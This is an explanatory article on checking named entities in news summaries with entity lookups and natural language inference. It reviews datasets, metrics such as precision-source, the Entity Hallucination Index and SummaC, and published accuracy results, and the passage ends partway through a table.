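# Checking named entities in news summaries with natural language inference

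## What is an entity error in a news summary, and what is natural language inference?

Automatic summarisation uses software to write a short version of a longer text. When the text is a news article, much of what a reader learns is names and figures, such as who did something, where, when and for how much money. Programs that paraphrase the article sometimes get these details wrong, and a sentence with the wrong name usually reads as smoothly as one with the right name. Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, is one way to find such errors without having a person compare every summary with its article.

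An invented article is enough to introduce the basic terms:

> Marlow Bay council voted seven to four on Tuesday to close the Harbour Street library. Councillor Ruth Adeyemi proposed the closure and voted for it. She expects it to save £400,000 a year. Councillor Tom Brandt was among the four who voted against it. The library will shut on 30 June.

Suppose three programs summarise it as follows:

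- Ruth Adeyemi proposed closing a Marlow Bay library, and Tom Brandt voted against it.
- Ruth Adeyemi proposed closing a Marlow Bay library, and Helen Forsyth voted against it.
- Tom Brandt proposed closing a Marlow Bay library, and Ruth Adeyemi voted against it.

The sentence that names Adeyemi as proposer and Brandt as opponent is correct. Helen Forsyth does not appear in the article. The sentence that names Brandt as proposer uses only names from the article but swaps them.

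### Kinds of entity error

A named entity is a span of text that names a person, place, organisation or similar thing, such as "Ruth Adeyemi" or "Marlow Bay". Many tools also count dates, amounts and other numbers, such as "30 June" and "£400,000". An entity hallucination, in the broad sense, is a named entity that a summary uses in a way the article does not support. Both faulty summaries above contain one.

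In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) used the term more narrowly, for names that never occur in the source. In their example, a model wrote that people in Italy and the Netherlands were likely to drink fewer cups of coffee than people in the UK. The article was about a study in Italy and the Netherlands and did not mention the UK. They set aside cases where all the names appear in the source but the relation between them is wrong, which they considered much harder to identify.

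The usual names for these two cases come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An intrinsic error misuses material from the article, as when Adeyemi and Brandt change places. An extrinsic error adds material that is not in the article, as with Helen Forsyth. The paper's example is a BBC report on Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system called him "Nigel Goldsmith", and "Nigel" is an extrinsic error. Another system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because the article mentioned both Khan and the office of mayor but did not describe him as a former mayor.

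*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) defines an error as intrinsic if the article contradicts it and extrinsic if the article neither supports nor contradicts it. This definition mostly agrees with the one from Maynez and colleagues, but the two arguably differ on the Khan example. The article identifies Boris Johnson as the current mayor and leaves open whether Khan ever held the job, which would make the error extrinsic under Huang and colleagues' definition. Error rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable. For names, Maynez and colleagues' definition is easier to apply because searching the article settles most cases.

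To measure how common each kind was, Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark unsupported words in 2,500 summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four systems wrote 2,000 of the summaries, and journalists wrote the other 500. Counting only words that all three annotators marked, 63% to 72% of the summaries contained an extrinsic error, depending on the system, and 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic one. These rates cover all unsupported words, not just names, and they do not carry over to current models because the systems are long out of date.

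A summary is faithful if the source article supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. If the council's minutes show that Helen Forsyth did vote against the closure, the summary that names her is factual but still unfaithful, because the article doesn't support it. If the reporter wrote 30 June but the library actually shuts on 30 July, a summary that repeats "30 June" is faithful but false. Checking a summary against the article alone can only test faithfulness, and there is disagreement over whether a correct name from outside the article should count as an error.

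### Finding the names

Named entity recognition (NER) software finds named entities in text and labels their type. Traditional systems label each word, while newer ones have a language model copy out the sentence and mark the entities, for instance with brackets.

What counts as an entity depends on the label set. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested systems on two standard general-purpose datasets. CoNLL2003 has four entity types (person, organisation, location and miscellaneous), while OntoNotes 5.0 has 18, including dates, money and plain numbers. A tool trained on the four-type scheme will not label "30 June" or "£400,000" in the library story. Training data for such items is not scarce. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), a collection of NER datasets in more than 50 languages, contains 104,510 labelled dates and 7,371 sums of money, compared with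 412,987 locations.

NER works well on ordinary text. The best systems that Zhan and colleagues compared had F1 scores of about 94 on CoNLL2003 and 92 on OntoNotes. F1 combines the share of entities found with the share of labels that are right, and 100 is perfect. Ambiguous names can be harder. In a small pilot test, *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* (2025), the popular open-source library spaCy found only 31% of the people, while Google's Gemini found 92%. Everything spaCy labeled as a person was one. The test is too small to rank the tools, but missed names are the more serious error here, because a name that NER misses is never checked.

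### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). For example, the premise could be "Tom Brandt was one of the four councillors who voted against closing the library."

| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Brandt opposed the closure. | Entailment | If the premise is true, so is this. |
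| Helen Forsyth voted against the closure. | Neutral | She may have been one of the other three. |
| Tom Brandt voted for the closure. | Contradiction | Both cannot be true of the same vote. |

An NLI model gives each of the three labels a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. For the Forsyth hypothesis, a good model might give 0.03 to entailment, 0.90 to neutral and 0.07 to contradiction. The entailment score is the probability of entailment, here 0.03.

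Two large datasets did much to make such models possible. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs with photo captions as premises. About 2,500 online workers saw the captions without the photos. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. If the caption describes two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is entailed, a sentence about puppies chasing a stick is neutral, and one about pets on a couch is a contradiction.

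Captions are short, literal descriptions of visible scenes and have little in common with a council report. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) in much the same way from ten kinds of written and spoken English. Its 433,000 pairs draw on sources that include government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and *Slate* magazine. MNLI was clearly harder, because a model that scored 86.7% on SNLI scored about 72% on it. Both are still in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) tests large language models on them. Neither is much like summary checking, though, because the average premise is only a sentence long (14 words in SNLI and 22 in MNLI), while a summary has to be checked against a whole article.

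The labels are also somewhat loose, because workers could draw on world knowledge as well as the premise. "Entailment" therefore means what a sensible reader would accept, which is a weaker standard than logical proof. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label a tenth of the pairs, all five labels agreed in only 58% of cases, although at least three agreed in 98%. Agreement was weakest for neutral, the label that an invented name will often deserve.

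When two sentences differ only in a name, it can be unclear whether they contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a sinking boat, identical except that one puts it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, but neutral if they may describe different boats. SNLI avoids most of this ambiguity by tying both sentences to one scene, so that a worker can assume they refer to the same dog or the same boat. The choice between neutral and contradiction matters less in summary checking, because the article doesn't support the changed name either way and the entailment score should be low.

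### The two news datasets

Most of the evidence on checking news summaries comes from two collections of articles. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) brought together six test sets, all of which draw on one or both collections. Every article in each collection comes with a reference summary, a human-written summary that serves as the model answer.

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading test. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) collected about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, along with the bullet points that both sites add to their stories. Models used each article to fill in a named entity that had been blanked out of one of its bullet points. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) then restored the order of each story's bullet points and treated them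 as a multi-sentence summary.

XSum, short for "extreme summarisation", has one-sentence summaries. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. BBC stories often open with a sentence that sums up the news, and the web page marks it with a tag of its own. The researchers cut that sentence out and made it the reference summary, leaving the rest of the article as the source. Their figures show how far the collections differ:

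| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per article | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Words per summary | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Sentences per summary | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Summary words absent from the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Summary word pairs absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |

CNN/DailyMail summaries stay fairly close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries are more abstractive, meaning they rephrase and condense more and copy less.

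Cutting out the opening sentence can remove details that the article doesn't repeat, because reporters often introduce the people and places in a story there. In the Goldsmith example, the BBC's opening sentence dates the mayoral election to 2016, a year that appears nowhere else in the text. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported words in 76.9% of the XSum reference summaries they examined, with extrinsic errors in 73.1% and intrinsic errors in 7.4%. Nan and colleagues found no match in the article for about a fifth of the names in XSum reference summaries.

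The journalists' sentences are unfaithful only to the truncated text that the dataset pairs them with. But training on such pairs rewards a model for supplying names that are not in the text it is given, and Nan and colleagues suspected that this was a main cause of entity hallucination. Agreement with the reference summary is also poor evidence of faithfulness on XSum, since the reference may itself contain names that a checker should flag. Results on XSum and on CNN/DailyMail are best read separately.

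### Scoring a checker

To find out how good a checker is, researchers run it on summaries that people have already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, 900 faithful and 100 not, with these invented results:

| | Checker passes it | Checker flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (900) | 810 | 90 |
| Unfaithful (100) | 40 | 60 |

Plain accuracy is the share of correct decisions, (810 + 60) / 1,000, or 87%. A checker that passes every summary would score higher, at 90%, because it would correctly pass all 900 faithful summaries, even though it would find no errors.

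Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (810/900 + 60/100) = ½ × (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.75

The checker that passes everything scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50, and a coin toss scores the same on average. Any score should therefore be compared with 50%, not with zero.

Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of faithful summaries in their six test sets ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. A checker that passed every summary would have a plain accuracy of 6.6% on one set and 90.6% on another, but a balanced accuracy of 50% on both. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make the same case for language models that grade other models' output. In one of their comparisons, violations made up 8.3% of 1,000 samples. One grader caught 76% of the violations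 and cleared 85% of the harmless samples, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second grader had the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first, which caught more violations, had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

The measure does not directly show how many flags are false alarms, and that number can be large when errors are rare. In the invented table, 90 of the 150 flags fall on faithful summaries. The measure also requires a yes-or-no decision, so someone has to choose the entailment score below which a summary fails. Laban and colleagues set that threshold separately for each test set, using labelled examples from the same source. A newsroom without its own labelled examples would have to guess the threshold, and might get worse results than the published figures.

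### The basic idea

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, apply natural language inference (NLI) to summaries by treating the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. A low entailment score suggests invented content. To check named entities, named entity recognition (NER) first picks out each name, date or number in the summary. An NLI model then scores whether the article entails what the summary says about it, and a low score marks that entity as a likely error.

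## How much can be learned by looking the names up in the article?

The simplest way to check names is to use software that picks out each name in the summary and searches the article for it, without an inference model. This is fast, and it catches a name like Helen Forsyth, who doesn't appear in the library story. But it can't be used to determine whether Ruth Adeyemi proposed or opposed the closure.

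### Precision-source

Nan and colleagues turned the search into a score. Precision-source is the share of named entities in a summary that have a match in the article:

precision-source = N(h∩s) / N(h)

Here h is the summary and s is the source article. N(h) is the number of named entities in the summary, and N(h∩s) is the number of those that match something in the article.

The matching rule is lenient. Articles often shorten names, so a name of several words matches if any part of it, even a single word, appears in the article. "Barack Obama" in the summary matches "Obama" in the article, and "Harvard University" matches "Harvard". Capitalization is ignored. A single stop word (a very common word such as "the") does not count as a match.

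The researchers used spaCy to find the names and kept seven of its entity types: people, organisations, countries and cities, other places, buildings, events, and national, religious or political groups. They skipped dates, times and numerals because the same date or number can be written in many forms, which makes a match hard to establish.

The summary in the coffee example has three names. Italy and the Netherlands occur in the article but the UK does not, so precision-source is 2/3, or about 0.67. The summary that adds Helen Forsyth to the library story also scores 2/3, because only Ruth Adeyemi and Marlow Bay occur in the article. The summary that swaps Adeyemi and Brandt scores 3/3, the same as the correct one, because all its names occur in the article.

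Swapped names are only one kind of error that gets through. Apart from the Goldsmith case, which comes from Maynez and colleagues, these examples are invented:

| Summary | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Names only Michelle Obama | Match on "Obama" |
| Nigel Goldsmith | Zac Goldsmith | Match on "Goldsmith" |
| Yale University | Harvard University | Match on "University" |
| Tom Brandt proposed the closure | Brandt voted against it | Match on "Tom Brandt" |
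| The library shuts on 30 July | 30 June | Not checked |

A stricter rule that required the whole name to appear in the article would catch the first three. It would also flag "Barack Obama" in any summary of an article where he appears only as "President Obama".

Dates and amounts need their own method. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) describes HERMAN, a system that learns to recognise dates, numbers and sums of money and to verify them against the article. A summarisation model usually produces several candidate summaries, and HERMAN moves up those whose quantities the article supports. The promoted summaries scored higher on the precision part of ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary, and people preferred them in a preliminary evaluation. HERMAN does more than look up each number, because it also tries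 to establish that the number occurs in a similar context.

### Scores on news summaries

By this measure, the reference summaries in XSum score about 79% and those in CNN/DailyMail about 97%. XSum's missing opening sentences account for most of the gap.

Nan and colleagues used the same rule to clean the training data. They deleted every reference sentence that contained an unmatched name, and dropped the article if no reference sentence remained. This removed about a third of the XSum training pairs (203,540 fell to 135,155) but only 321 of the 287,112 in CNN/DailyMail. They then trained BART, at the time a widely used summarisation model, on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset. On XSum, its precision-source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, so the share of unmatched names fell from 6.4% to 1.8%. On CNN/DailyMail, the score had little room to improve and rose from 99.4% to 99.9%.

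The improvement on XSum is large, but the filter and the score share a matching rule, so the improvement shows that BART learned to write names the rule can find, not necessarily that it uses them correctly. In a sample output about police cameras, the model trained on unfiltered data wrote "Pembrokeshire", while the one trained on filtered data correctly wrote "Powys". The coffee story is a less clear case, because the filtered model avoided the mistake about the UK by writing that a desire for coffee may be in our DNA, without naming a country. A model can do well on precision-source by using fewer names, and the score is undefined for a summary without names, since N(h) is zero.

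The 93.6% is also a favorable starting point because the researchers filtered the test set too. This left 7,574 of 11,299 articles, so BART was not tested on articles whose reference summaries had unmatched names. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, reported no such filtering and found no match for about 28% of the entities in BART's XSum summaries. The gap is wide, but the two results are not directly comparable because the 28% includes dates and quantities and comes from a different NER tool.

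To check the score's accuracy, Nan and colleagues compared 10 randomly chosen XSum reference summaries with their articles and found every name correctly recognised and matched. XSum references contain about two names each, so the check covered roughly twenty names, and twenty correct results are compatible with a true error rate above one in ten. The check was also limited to summaries written by journalists, who are unlikely to produce the sort of name the lenient rule gets wrong, such as "Nigel Goldsmith".

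### Detecting unfaithful summaries

Laban and colleagues tested a name lookup, NER-Overlap, as a baseline on their six test sets. It uses spaCy to find named entities, such as people, locations and organisations, and flags a summary if it contains one that is not in the article. Its balanced accuracy averaged 56.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

NER-Overlap did better on XSum summaries than on CNN/DailyMail summaries. It scored 63.3% on the one test set that draws only on XSum, where only one of the seven other methods did better. It scored 60.9% on a set that mixes the two collections, and between 52.0% and 56.8% on the four CNN/DailyMail sets. This makes sense, because XSum models often add names that aren't in the article, and a lookup can find those. Errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries seldom involve such names.

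NER-Overlap was the fastest method in the comparison, processing 55,900 documents a minute on a single graphics card, about 130 times the speed of the most accurate method. A lookup is therefore worth running first, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence that the summary is faithful.

### The Entity Hallucination Index

A more elaborate score also compares the summary with a reference summary. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, combine indices for entities, relations and quantities into a Composite Hallucination Index. The entity part is the Entity Hallucination Index (EHI). Despite the name, a higher value is meant to indicate a more faithful summary.

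Let I be the set of names in the article, R the set in the reference summary and G the set in the generated summary, and write n(X) for the number of names in a set X. The index has five terms:

- Extractiveness: EF = 3n(I∩R∩G) / (n(I) + n(R) + n(G))
- Positive hallucination: PH = 2n(R∩G) / (n(R) + n(G))
- Over-focus: OF = 2n(I∩G) / (n(I) + n(G))
- Negative hallucination: NH = the share of names in G that are in neither I nor R
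- Lost focus: LF = (n(R) − n(I∩R) + n(I∩R∩G)) / (n(R) + n(G))

The first two count in the summary's favour and the other three against it:

EHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF)

The need for a reference summary is a serious limitation for a newsroom, because an editor who already had a good human-written summary of a new article would have little reason to generate another.

There is also a problem with the formula as printed. Take a summary whose names are exactly those of the article and the reference. Then EF, PH and OF are all 1, NH is 0 and LF is 1/2, which gives

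EHI = 2e / (2e + 1 + e + e^½) ≈ 0.50

So a summary with exactly the right names gets about half marks. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so the numerator is at most 2e and the three penalties add at least 1 each to the denominator. The score therefore cannot exceed 2e / (2e + 3), or about 0.64. By the same reasoning, it cannot fall below 2 / (2 + 3e), or about 0.197. Yet two of the paper's case studies have scores outside this range. A financial summary with correct entities and a wrong growth rate has an EHI of 0.92, and another case study has 0.19.

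Part of the problem is that the formulas for two of the penalties do not match their descriptions, so both penalties can rise as the summary improves. Over-focus (OF) is meant to measure names that the summary takes from the article but the reference leaves out. Its formula counts all names that the summary shares with the article, including those also in the reference. Lost focus (LF) is meant to measure reference names that the summary omits. But when all the reference names occur in the article, its formula reduces to n(R∩G) / (n(R) + n(G)), which rises as the summary keeps more of them.

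In the library story, the score changes little when names are wrong. If the article and the reference both name only Marlow Bay, Adeyemi and Brandt, the correct summary scores 0.50. Replacing Brandt with Helen Forsyth lowers the score to 0.45, and swapping Adeyemi and Brandt leaves it at 0.50.

The earlier paper *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2025) has a similar inconsistency. It uses the same overall formula as a training reward for meeting summaries and states that the index equals 1 when all three penalties are zero. This is incorrect, because e^0 is 1 and the denominator still exceeds the numerator by 3. The paper also gives one summary a score of 0.12, which is below the minimum under the 2026 definitions. The published values presumably come from code that differs from the printed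 equations.

That makes the reported correlations hard to interpret, but they are not encouraging in any case. Katwe and colleagues used SummEval, a set of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles that 16 systems summarised. People had rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and consistency is the quality closest to faithfulness. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the index and the raters put everything in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship:

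| What the ratings cover | Correlation with EHI |
|---|---|
| 16 systems, average of all four qualities | 0.58 |
| 16 systems, consistency only | 0.15 |
| 1,600 single summaries, consistency | 0.058 |

The 0.58 is only slightly higher than the result for ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-2 correlates at 0.55 with the average and 0.13 with consistency, almost the same pattern as EHI, and both measures correlate at 0.62 with relevance. EHI seems to reward summaries that mention what the reference mentions. For single summaries, the correlation of 0.058 is close to zero. The researchers point out that 81.6% of the summaries have the top consistency rating, which makes a high correlation difficult for any measure, but MiniCheck, a trained checker, reached 0.38 on the same summaries.

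The quantity index uses the same kind of formula, with looser matching. Two numbers match if they are within 5% of each other, which allows for rounding. A summary of the library story could give the saving as £385,000 and still pass. Taken literally, the rule means 2019 would also match 2016, although the paper has a separate mode for comparing dates.

### False alarms

A lookup also flags names that are perfectly correct. The best count comes from Akani and colleagues, who examined 290 entities in 50 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. They chose 145 entities that occurred in the article in exactly the same form and 145 that did not, and three annotators judged each one. Their percentages work out to these numbers for the 145 without an exact match:

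| | Entities |
|---|---|
| Another form of something in the article | 86 |
| Not in the article, but the annotators could infer it | 17 |
| Not in the article, and the annotators could not infer it | 42 |

An exact search would flag all 145, but the annotators judged only 42 of them (29%) to be hallucinations. Most of the rest were misspellings or alternative forms, such as a date in another format or "Big Apple" for New York. The lenient rule in precision-source would match some of these, but it would also produce the false matches described above.

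Looking names up in the article does not solve the problem of acronyms. In *Text2KGBench* (2023), a test of how well language models turn sentences into structured facts, a sentence contained "NATO", the model wrote "North Atlantic Treaty Organization", and the automatic check counted the full name as a hallucination. Under precision-source, the full name would match only if a word like "treaty" or "north" happened to occur elsewhere in the article, so a correct result would be a coincidence. A list of acronyms helps, and Katwe and colleagues expand "WHO" to "World Health Organization".

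Synonyms are harder to list. In their medical example, the article has "myocardial infarction", the reference has "MI" and the summary has "heart attack". These all mean the same condition, but the software treats them as three unrelated entities. A faithful summary in everyday terms got an EHI of 0.272, lower than the 0.298 for a summary with invented conditions. Linking the terms through the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary, raised the faithful summary's score to 0.470 and the invented one's to 0.345. Over 50 medical articles the average gain was only 0.007, so this seems to be a severe problem in a few summaries and a minor one in most. News has a similar problem with nicknames, married names, and companies known by a brand name.

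Further mistakes come from coreference, which is when different expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. If the software does not link "Ruth Adeyemi" and "Councillor Adeyemi", it counts two names, and Katwe and colleagues list such inflated counts among the failures of their index. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, had to link people in summaries to people in articles to measure gender bias. They chose a newswire collection in which annotators had already marked which expressions referred to the same person. Newly generated summaries and ordinary news articles do not have these annotations.

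NER errors affect every version of the check. Zhan and colleagues found that missed names, which drop out of N(h), made up 45.5% of a traditional tagger's errors. The most common error for language models was assigning the wrong type, at 38.2%. The check counts only certain types, so it may skip an organisation with the wrong label. The language model they examined in detail also marked more ordinary words as names, each of which could cause a false alarm.

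Outside news, these failures can make a score hard to interpret. Datta, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, apply essentially the same measure to Indian court judgments under the name NEPrec, again with spaCy. GPT-4 scored 76.4% on a sample of 50 judgments. A T5 model with extra training on legal text scored 83.8%, and a small Gemma model with similar training scored 48.3%. It seems unlikely that half the names in a summary are invented. *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs* (2023), which used the measure earlier, warned that names in Indian legal documents are difficult to identify, and this difficulty may account for some of the shortfall.

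### Names that are present but misused

Better name lists and better NER would reduce false alarms, but they would not catch a name that appears in the article but is in the wrong place in the summary. In the sample from Akani and colleagues, annotators judged that about 10% of the entities found in the article were used incorrectly, whether or not the summary wrote them in the same form.

Misused names from the article may well be the larger problem on CNN/DailyMail. In the wider set of summaries from which the sample was drawn, an average of only 4.6% of entities had no match in the article. If the sample's rates held there, about 3% of all entities would be hallucinations and 9% to 10% would be misused names from the article. A lookup would then miss about three entity errors for every one it could catch. This estimate is rough because the sample included only summaries with at least one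 entity that lacked an exact match, and such summaries may be worse than average.

Sometimes the name is right but the description is invented. In an example from Steen and Markert, a BART summary described Melissa Levin as the first female executive of her company, which the article did not support. Searching the article for her name would not reveal the error, because the name does appear there.

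More recent systems also make such errors. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok litigation and policy in the US. They found at least one hallucination in 30% of the outputs. Typically, the system added an unsupported description of a source or turned someone's opinion into a general statement. Most errors involved no invented entity or number.

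All of this points to what the sentence says about the name, which a lookup ignores. The relation index from Katwe and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that this matters. It compares subject, verb and object, so it can at least detect that the wrong person proposed the closure. Across the 16 systems, its correlation with human consistency ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.15 for the entity index. Sixteen systems are a small sample, and the doubts about the printed formulas apply here as well.

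## How does an entailment model judge a summary against a whole article?

An entailment model uses the sentence around a name, so in principle it can distinguish the councillor who proposed a closure from the one who opposed it. The main difficulty is the article's length, since most NLI models are trained on pairs of single sentences.

### Early failures

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used NLI to choose among candidate summaries. They split the article and each candidate into sentences, found the article sentence that best supported each summary sentence, and averaged these best scores:

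σ(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ)

S is a candidate summary with sentences s₁ to sₙ, d is a sentence from the article, and N(d, sⱼ) is the entailment score with d as the premise and sⱼ as the hypothesis. The candidate with the highest σ ranks first.

They tried this on 107 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with five candidates of which at least one was correct and at least one incorrect. The summarisation system's own first choice was wrong for 42.1% of the articles. Re-ranking with decomposable attention, an early type of NLI model, raised this to 51.4%, about the same as a random choice (50.7%). A stronger model called ESIM lowered it to 39.3%, and BERT, a then-new pre-trained language model, lowered it to 28.0%. When the researchers then used ESIM on 100 articles from the test set, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Fourteen summaries got worse and 11 got better, so the rise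 may well be chance. They did not have BERT available for this test, and it might have done better.

In a simpler test, Falke and colleagues used single source sentences instead of whole articles. They paired each of 373 source sentences with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and counted how often a model scored the incorrect one at least as high as the correct one. ESIM did so in 32.4% of cases and BERT in 35.9%, while people chose wrongly in 16.1%. In one case, the source sentence was about a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser that opened for inspection a day after his death. In the incorrect summary sentence, the house was "built for inspection". All five models tested gave this sentence an entailment score of at least 96%, probably because nearly all its words occur in the source.

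*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used the whole article as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis. On 503 hand-labelled sentences, BERT did barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 51.5% after training on MNLI and 52.1% after training on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

Removing all the neutral examples before training may not explain the earlier result. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, kept the neutral examples, counted them as "not entailed", and got 51.9% on the same sentences with a newer model.

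### Is length the problem?

Mishra and colleagues thought so. The articles behind those 503 sentences average 546 words, about 25 times the length of an MNLI premise. To get training data with longer premises, they converted reading-comprehension tests into NLI. The passage became the premise, and software rewrote each question and answer option as a statement, which became the hypothesis. They then trained the same language model, RoBERTa, on each dataset in turn:

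| Training data | Average premise, in words | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, tested on whole articles | 22 | 51.9% |
| MNLI, tested on separate sentences | 22 | 69.9% |
| CosmosQA | 75 | 56.0% |
| DREAM | 110 | 75.7% |
| MultiRC | 252 | 82.0% |
| RACE | 271 | 86.6% |

Accuracy rises with the length of the training passages. The amount of training data doesn't explain how the datasets rank, since DREAM has 6,116 examples and CosmosQA has 23,766. But the datasets also differ in the kind of reasoning they require, so length may not be the only cause.

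The MNLI model did well on short texts, picking the correct sentence in 81.8% of Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs. When given whole articles and whole summaries, it ranked a correct summary first only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Splitting the texts into sentences raised this to 66.4%, and training on RACE raised it to 75.7%.

However, Falke and colleagues had already split their texts, so length can't explain their results. Their models were also weak. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes and Herudek, 2020) reported more promising results on the ranking task with models trained on Adversarial NLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples.

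### SummaC

Laban and colleagues returned to sentence pairs with better NLI models. Their method, SummaC, has a version that needs no further training, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot"), which works as follows:

1. Split the article and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with the article sentence as the premise and the summary sentence as the hypothesis, and keep the entailment scores.
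3. For each summary sentence, take the highest score.
4. Average these highest scores over the summary.

Their example has four article sentences and three summary sentences, which makes twelve pairs:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
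| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The summary's score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Nothing in the article supports the third sentence, and without it the score would be 0.985. When the same researchers gave an NLI model the whole article and the whole summary at once, it output a 0.91 probability of entailment, missing the error. The table also shows an editor which sentence to check, unlike a single score for the whole text.

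Falke and colleagues used the same formula, so the improvement since 2019 must come from the NLI model. Laban and colleagues confirmed this by testing different models in SummaC-ZS. Decomposable attention trained on SNLI, one of the models used in 2019, reached a balanced accuracy of only 56.9% on their six test sets. A large BERT-type model reached 72.1% after training on MNLI and VitaminC, a dataset that pairs each claim with two similar Wikipedia sentences, only one of which supports it.

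Averaging the sentence scores can hide a single wrong name. Suppose a summary has four sentences, of which three score 0.98 and the one with an invented name scores 0.04. The average is about 0.75. A faithful summary that paraphrases heavily might score 0.70 on every sentence, and would rank below the one with the invented name. Taking the lowest sentence score avoids this, but then a single mistake by the NLI model can give a faithful summary a low score.

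Taking the highest score in each column is risky too, since one accidental high score is enough to pass a sentence. The other version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses all the scores in the column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 bins, each 0.02 wide. With only five bins, the first summary sentence above would give the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the third would give 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small convolutional layer, which amounts to one learned weight per bin, turns the counts into a score for the sentence, and the summary's score is again the average. The weights were trained on 10,000 examples from the artificial data that Kryściński and colleagues made for their own checker, FactCC. A low score from this version is harder to trace to a particular part of the article.

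On the six test sets, the average balanced accuracy was 61.3% for an MNLI model reading whole texts, 72.1% for SummaC-ZS and 74.4% for SummaC-Conv. The averages hide large differences:

| | Whole texts, MNLI model | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues' test set (CNN/DailyMail) | 61.3% | 83.8% | 89.5% |
| Maynez and colleagues' test set (XSum) | 57.5% | 58.4% | 66.4% |
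| Average of all six | 61.3% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

On XSum, SummaC-ZS was hardly better than the whole-text model and worse than looking up the names. SummaC-Conv's 89.5% may also be somewhat too high, because the model learned its weights from artificial data made by the same team that built the test set.

### Splitting or better training data?

The step from 61.3% to 72.1% combines two changes, because SummaC-ZS both split the texts and used a model that had also learned from VitaminC. Laban and colleagues separated the two by varying the granularity, meaning the size of the pieces. These are average balanced accuracies over the six test sets, in per cent:

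| Article pieces | Summary pieces | MNLI only: ZS | MNLI only: Conv | MNLI + VitaminC: ZS | MNLI + VitaminC: Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Whole | Sentences | 57.4 | – | 73.1 | – |
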